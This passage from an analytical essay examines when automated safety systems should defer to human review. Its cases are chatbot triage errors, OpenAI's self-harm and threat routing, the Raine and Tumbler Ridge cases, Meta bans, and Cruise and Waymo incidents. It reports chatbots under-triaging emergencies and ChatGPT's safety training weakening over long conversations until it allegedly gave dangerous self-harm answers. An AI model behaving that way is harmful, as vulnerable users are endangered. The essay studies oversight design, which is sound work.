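Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 overstated the urgency of the case, and chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate more of the milder cases. A company can therefore reduce misses by making its chatbot more cautious, but it will send more people to hospital unnecessarily. The pattern held when the researchers removed the four categories and asked for a one-sentence recommendation. The chatbots then recommended immediate care in 96% of emergencies, compared with 94% before, so the objection to forced choices does not apply here in the same way.

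In many of the 23 missed cases, the chatbot recognised that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe. It still chose the slower option because the person had no active suicidal intent, was not violent, or lacked some other standard sign of an emergency. A banner triggered by talk of suicide would probably miss such people too, even if it worked exactly as designed.

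Weilnhammer and colleagues accessed the models through a programming interface, without the safety software that companies add to their consumer products, so their results do not measure crisis banners. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

Nearly all the models came out between March 2025 and March 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. Greater general ability may not be enough to solve the problem. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. The share of emergencies recognised rose by 7 and 4 percentage points in two families, stayed the same in one and fell by 4 points in the other. The design of the product may matter as much as the model. They cite a test in which OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health vignettes.

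### Why stated confidence would not have caught the misses

A fixed response protects only the people whose danger the software recognises. In the 15-chatbot test, the chatbots reported high confidence in their answers in all 23 missed emergencies, so sending cases to a human reviewer whenever a chatbot was unsure would have caught none of them.

Reported confidence was high in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, so a rule that sent doubtful answers to a reviewer would have flagged only about 73. None of those 73 was a missed emergency. Moving the threshold would not have fixed the rule, because a threshold strict enough to include the 23 missed emergencies would also have included nearly every other case.

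The confidence percentages that ChatGPT Health gave were hardly more useful, averaging 79.3% for right answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Even that small gap seems to have arisen because some vignettes were easier than others, since confidence did not reliably distinguish right from wrong answers to the same vignette. The percentages are too poorly calibrated to use as the probability p in the cost model.

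The recommended urgency would have been a better guide. All 23 missed emergencies went into the "24 to 48 hours" category, just below the top, so a person who read every case in that category would have seen them. The published error rates imply that the category held roughly 580 answers, or about 25 for each missed emergency. Although that is a lot of reading, the result supports having people review the middle band, provided that they look for cases that belong higher up as well as for false alarms.

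The reviewers would need to be good at judging urgency. Two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same urgency level only 63% of the time, and they disagreed more about the middle levels than about emergencies or routine cases. Emergencies would also be much rarer among real users than in a test where they make up a quarter of the cases, so a reviewer might read hundreds of conversations to find one.

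## Case reports from deployed AI systems

OpenAI employs people to read some of the alarming conversations that its software finds in ChatGPT. In August 2025, it chose those conversations mainly by who was in danger rather than how great the danger was. Lawsuits, company letters and news reports describe two cases, one of a kind that was sent to human reviewers and one of a kind that generally was not. Other reports cover Meta's account bans and two companies' driverless cars.

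### How OpenAI routes threats and self-harm

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a small trained team reviewed conversations in which software detected that a user was planning to harm other people. The team could ban the account, and could refer the case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. If a user expressed suicidal intent, ChatGPT was trained to reply supportively and give crisis line details. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for the unique privacy of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

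This design sorts cases by the kind of harm rather than by severity, so it is not a three-band design. A half-formed plan to attack a neighbour could reach a human reviewer, while an adult who intended to die that night got a phone number. The suicidal adult's case still skipped human review, which is the outcome that critics of the top band object to.

Privacy is a stronger reason to avoid calling the police than to keep staff from reading the conversation. A review by trained staff is less intrusive than a police visit, and OpenAI already let staff read threats against other people. Fear of the police can also stop people from seeking help, one of the concerns Koko's designers tried to address. OpenAI did not mention in the announcement whether staff ever read conversations about self-harm.

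OpenAI admitted two weaknesses in its automated safeguards. Its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content and let through material it should have blocked. The model's safety training could also become less effective in a long conversation. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules.

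The company has since added human reviewers for some self-harm cases.

| Who is in danger | August 2025 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | Staff review, with a possible ban or police referral | Broader criteria for telling the police |
| A teenage user | Supportive reply and hotline | From September 2025, staff review, then an alert to a linked parent |
| An adult user | Supportive reply and hotline | From May 2026, staff review, then an alert to a contact the user has chosen |

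OpenAI gives privacy less weight when the user is under 18. It accepted that it would sometimes alert parents when a teenager was in no real danger, and thought this better than staying silent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also said the company would contact the authorities if a suicidal user under 18 faced imminent harm and it could not reach the parents.

The adult version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), has a harmless automatic step followed by an intrusive one that requires human review. When software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT immediately tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, and only they can trigger the notification, which includes no transcript. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, which is fast for a large company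 but slow for someone in immediate danger. Koko's moderators took 77 seconds on average, though they were judging short posts.

ChatGPT's crisis feature can alert someone only if the user has already set up a contact. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. An adult who has never heard of the feature still gets roughly what OpenAI offered in August 2025.

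NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million users discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. A million reviews a week would take about 535 full-time staff at 77 seconds each, or about 2,100 at five minutes each. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, so staffing needs alone do not rule out having people review every such conversation. It is harder to justify having strangers read a million people's most private conversations every week when most of them probably involve no immediate danger. This privacy concern favors human review of only a small band of the gravest cases, but a three-band design leaves that band to software.

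### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI. The following account of the software's flags comes from their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), and no court has yet ruled on whether it is true.

The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for signs of self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The software allegedly never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

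The last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, allegedly scored 0%. If so, the system missed the most dangerous item, and a rule that sent only high-scoring items to a reviewer would have left it out. The earlier flags would have been a better trigger, because a reviewer who opened the conversation for any of the 23 highest-scoring messages could have read the history around it. According to the complaint, Adam told ChatGPT about a suicide attempt 20 days before he died, which would have left time for a person to review the conversation.

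It is less clear what that person could have done. OpenAI introduced its alerts to parents only after Adam's death, and it said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. A reviewer might have closed his account, which would have ended the harmful replies but not alerted anyone who could help him. Under the present rules, staff could alert his parents if they had linked their account to his, an option that would have made review much more useful.

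OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing reported by Claims Journal (2025), it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts went back years before he used it, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, citing terms that prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively.

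The parents agree that ChatGPT suggested help several times, but say that it then continued the conversation and gave dangerous answers. The fixed response apparently appeared many times. The dispute is over what else the chatbot wrote and whether that contributed to his death.

OpenAI's count, if right, is evidence both for and against the design. If ChatGPT has already suggested help to the same person fifty times, another suggestion will probably not be enough. Claude Code's auto mode returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row, on the sensible assumption that repeated blocks mean something unusual is happening. A chatbot could treat repeated crisis messages the same way and send the conversation to a human reviewer, even if no single message scored very high.

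The parents also criticise OpenAI's choice of fixed response. They allege that its guidelines called for ChatGPT to refuse outright to discuss self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI instructed it to let users feel heard and never to quit the conversation. OpenAI says instead that it had trained its models to respond supportively since early 2023. Either response can be reasonably defended. A refusal cannot supply dangerous details, but it may feel like a rejection to someone who has just confided in the chatbot. A supportive conversation avoids that rejection, but it depends on the model behaving well for hundreds of messages.

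According to the complaint, OpenAI's tests suggest that this is difficult. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions in tests with a single prompt and 73.5% in tests with several turns. The multi-turn tests may also have been harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. The tests of crisis banners and psychiatric triage also used single messages, so they may make chatbots look more reliable than they are with a user who returns every night.

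### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a young woman in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that human staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

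*OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that on 10 February 2026 the woman killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police.

The detector flagged the case, a person read it, and there were eight months to consider it. The reviewers still under-triaged it, meaning they judged it less serious than it was. Human review is therefore not sufficient, even when it happens early.

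The written threshold probably contributed to that. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence and that some employees wanted to alert the police. The company decided the content fell short of its threshold. People made this decision, but under a rule that required signs of a plan, and someone thinking about an attack may never describe a plan to a chatbot. Human review adds less when reviewers have to apply such a rule than when they can say it does not fit the case.

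The ban did little to protect anyone outside ChatGPT, and it failed to keep her off the service. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but that the company found her second account only after her name became public.

OpenAI later told a court that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The company also described her complaining about product updates from the autumn of 2025. Since the ban was in June, she must have been using another account by then. The figures do not show how many of the refusals came after the ban, or how many concerned violence. Even so, the pattern resembles the Raine case, in which an automatic response was also repeated many times without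 stopping the user.

The company has changed its rule. O'Leary wrote that reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds a stage in which staff use structured criteria to investigate the most serious cases in more depth.

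A broader rule will send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone, such as novelists or angry teenagers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the more than 200 referrals it made that quarter. At that pace, it would make about 800 a year. Suppose that just one of the 800 led the police to prevent an attack. The referrals would be worthwhile if the attack would have done more than 799 times as much harm as an unnecessary police inquiry. Most readers would probably accept that an attack that kills eight people meets that threshold. The argument weakens if the police can seldom act on violent talk, or if some of their visits to mentally ill people go badly.

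Nobody knows what the police would have done in June 2025. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting, and the province sued the company in September 2026. OpenAI has asked the courts to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) stresses that every claim in the province's suit is untested and that no court has applied such a duty to warn to an AI company.

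Giansante argues that legislators should set the reporting threshold, as they do for banks that notice signs of money laundering, because companies now face no consequences for setting it badly. A legal duty would have stopped OpenAI from relying on its own definition. It might also lead companies to report almost anything to protect themselves, leaving the police to find the dangerous cases among many more reports.

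OpenAI is automating more of its response to violent conversations. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give more conservative answers when recent chats contain warning signs, and the company plans to let it end conversations that fixate on violence. Ending a conversation is a reasonable first step if a person then reads it, but without that review the user can just open another one.

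### Meta's wrongful bans

In 2025, Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. In July, the BBC reported on three people whom Instagram had accused of this. Meta restored their accounts after the BBC raised the cases with the company's press office.

It is unclear how much of this was automatic. Meta told the BBC that it used a combination of people and technology to find and remove accounts that broke its rules, and that it was not aware of a rise in wrongful suspensions. Many of the banned users blamed AI. Meta did not publicly explain what its systems had detected in the three cases, or whether an employee had looked at the accounts before the bans. The bans could plausibly have been fully automatic or the result of hurried human decisions.

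The appeals are better documented. Meta said people could appeal if they thought it had made a mistake. A petition with more than 27,000 signatures called that process unfit for purpose, and the three people in the BBC's report had their cases resolved only after a journalist stepped in. If Meta's staff could see the mistake once the press office asked, someone with the same information could probably have seen it when the user first appealed.

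Requiring human review before acting on suspected child exploitation is difficult, because a delay may leave a child in danger or an image in circulation. But Meta could hide the suspect material and freeze the account within seconds, then have a person review the case before it permanently bans the user for child exploitation. Hiding the material and freezing the account protect the child and are easy to undo, while the ban and the accusation behind it do most of the damage to an innocent user.

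Recent figures from other companies suggest how much a reviewer might add. OpenAI released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at fal, one of the first firms to test it, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another firm, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Some of fal's unconfirmed flags may have been known material or have broken other rules, but 72% is still far below the roughly 98% at which reviewing a ban first stopped being worthwhile in the cost model.

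OpenAI's new response is milder than a permanent ban, so a false alarm harms the user much less. When ChatGPT detects an attempt to find abusive material, it shows a warning and a source of help, OpenAI removes the conversation, and the user loses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

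Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, for which the fixed response was to pull over out of traffic. One of the car's cameras had a view of the woman's legs, but the software did not classify or track them as belonging to a person.

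The car moved off within seconds without human approval, so Cruise's remote staff had no real chance to intervene. If it had stayed where it was until a remote worker had looked at the camera images, it would have blocked a lane for a minute or two. The woman would still have been hurt and trapped, but the car would not have dragged her. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

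The software correctly detected a collision but misclassified it, and the right response depended on the type of collision. A score for the probability or severity of a crash would not have helped, since both were already as high as they could be. Cruise's designers had assumed that the roadside was the safe place to be, which is usually true, but in this case moving at all did serious harm. Alarm engineers would say that the trip, meaning the automatic safety response, had no known safe state.

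Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. The new response is also predetermined, but it gives a person time to find out what happened.

### Waymo and the power cut

Two years later, driverless cars in the same city caused trouble by waiting for remote workers. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut disabled many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, explained a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its driverless cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is right.

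Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with no working traffic lights that day. The power cut caused a surge in the cars' requests for confirmation, and the remote staff fell behind. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and said they had worked in smaller power cuts.

This is the queue described in the cost model. Dozens of stationary cars at important junctions can block a district, whereas one is only a nuisance. The requests were nearly identical. Once a worker had confirmed that the power was out, the main question was answered for every car in the area, yet each car still sent its own request. Waymo's remedy was to give the whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed more decisively.

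The Cruise car needed human help because its situation was rare and its software had misunderstood it. Most of Waymo's cars were in a situation their software could already handle. In both cases, a single car could have stayed still while a person reviewed the situation without causing much trouble. A rule that sends cases to human review by severity would not distinguish a trapped pedestrian from a real emergency that a car can handle alone. A more useful rule would consider whether the case is unusual and how many other cars are waiting for the same answer.

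### Which cases become public

A case report can show that a failure is possible and how it happened. Exponent's analysis of one collision is enough to establish that a car can detect a crash and then respond in a harmful way. The OpenAI letter establishes that a person can read an alarming conversation in time and still not pass it on. Such reports cannot show how often these failures happen, because nobody knows how many similar cases ended well.

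Publicity makes this worse because it exposes some kinds of error much more than others. A missed danger that ends in a death can lead to a lawsuit, a government inquiry and years of reporting. Families were still suing OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, and the court had coordinated some of the cases into one proceeding. A person who rang a crisis line because ChatGPT suggested it has no reason to tell anyone. Wrongful bans come to light mainly when the user is persistent and finds a journalist, and people may be too embarrassed to mention a needless police visit.

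Companies respond to the errors that people can see. OpenAI made it easier to refer users to the police after a case in which it had not done so. Cruise programmed its cars to stay still after one had wrongly moved, and Waymo programmed its cars to move after some had wrongly stopped. Each change makes sense for the case that prompted it but increases the risk of the opposite error, which may be happening unseen and which the company can find only by looking for it.

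Lawsuits distort the picture further because each side chooses which evidence to present. The Raine family counted flagged messages, and OpenAI counted referrals to help. Both counts could be accurate, but neither shows the proportion of dangerous moments at which ChatGPT responded well.

Companies have the records needed to calculate rates. Cruise estimated in its recall documents that, without the new software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even with that wide range, the estimate is more useful to a regulator than an account of one crash. OpenAI plans to publish community safety reports from early 2027. If they give only the number of referrals, they will show only the reviewers' workload. To judge whether people are reviewing the right cases, readers would also need to know how many conversations the software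 flagged at each level, what staff found when they read a random sample from each level, and how many appeals succeeded.
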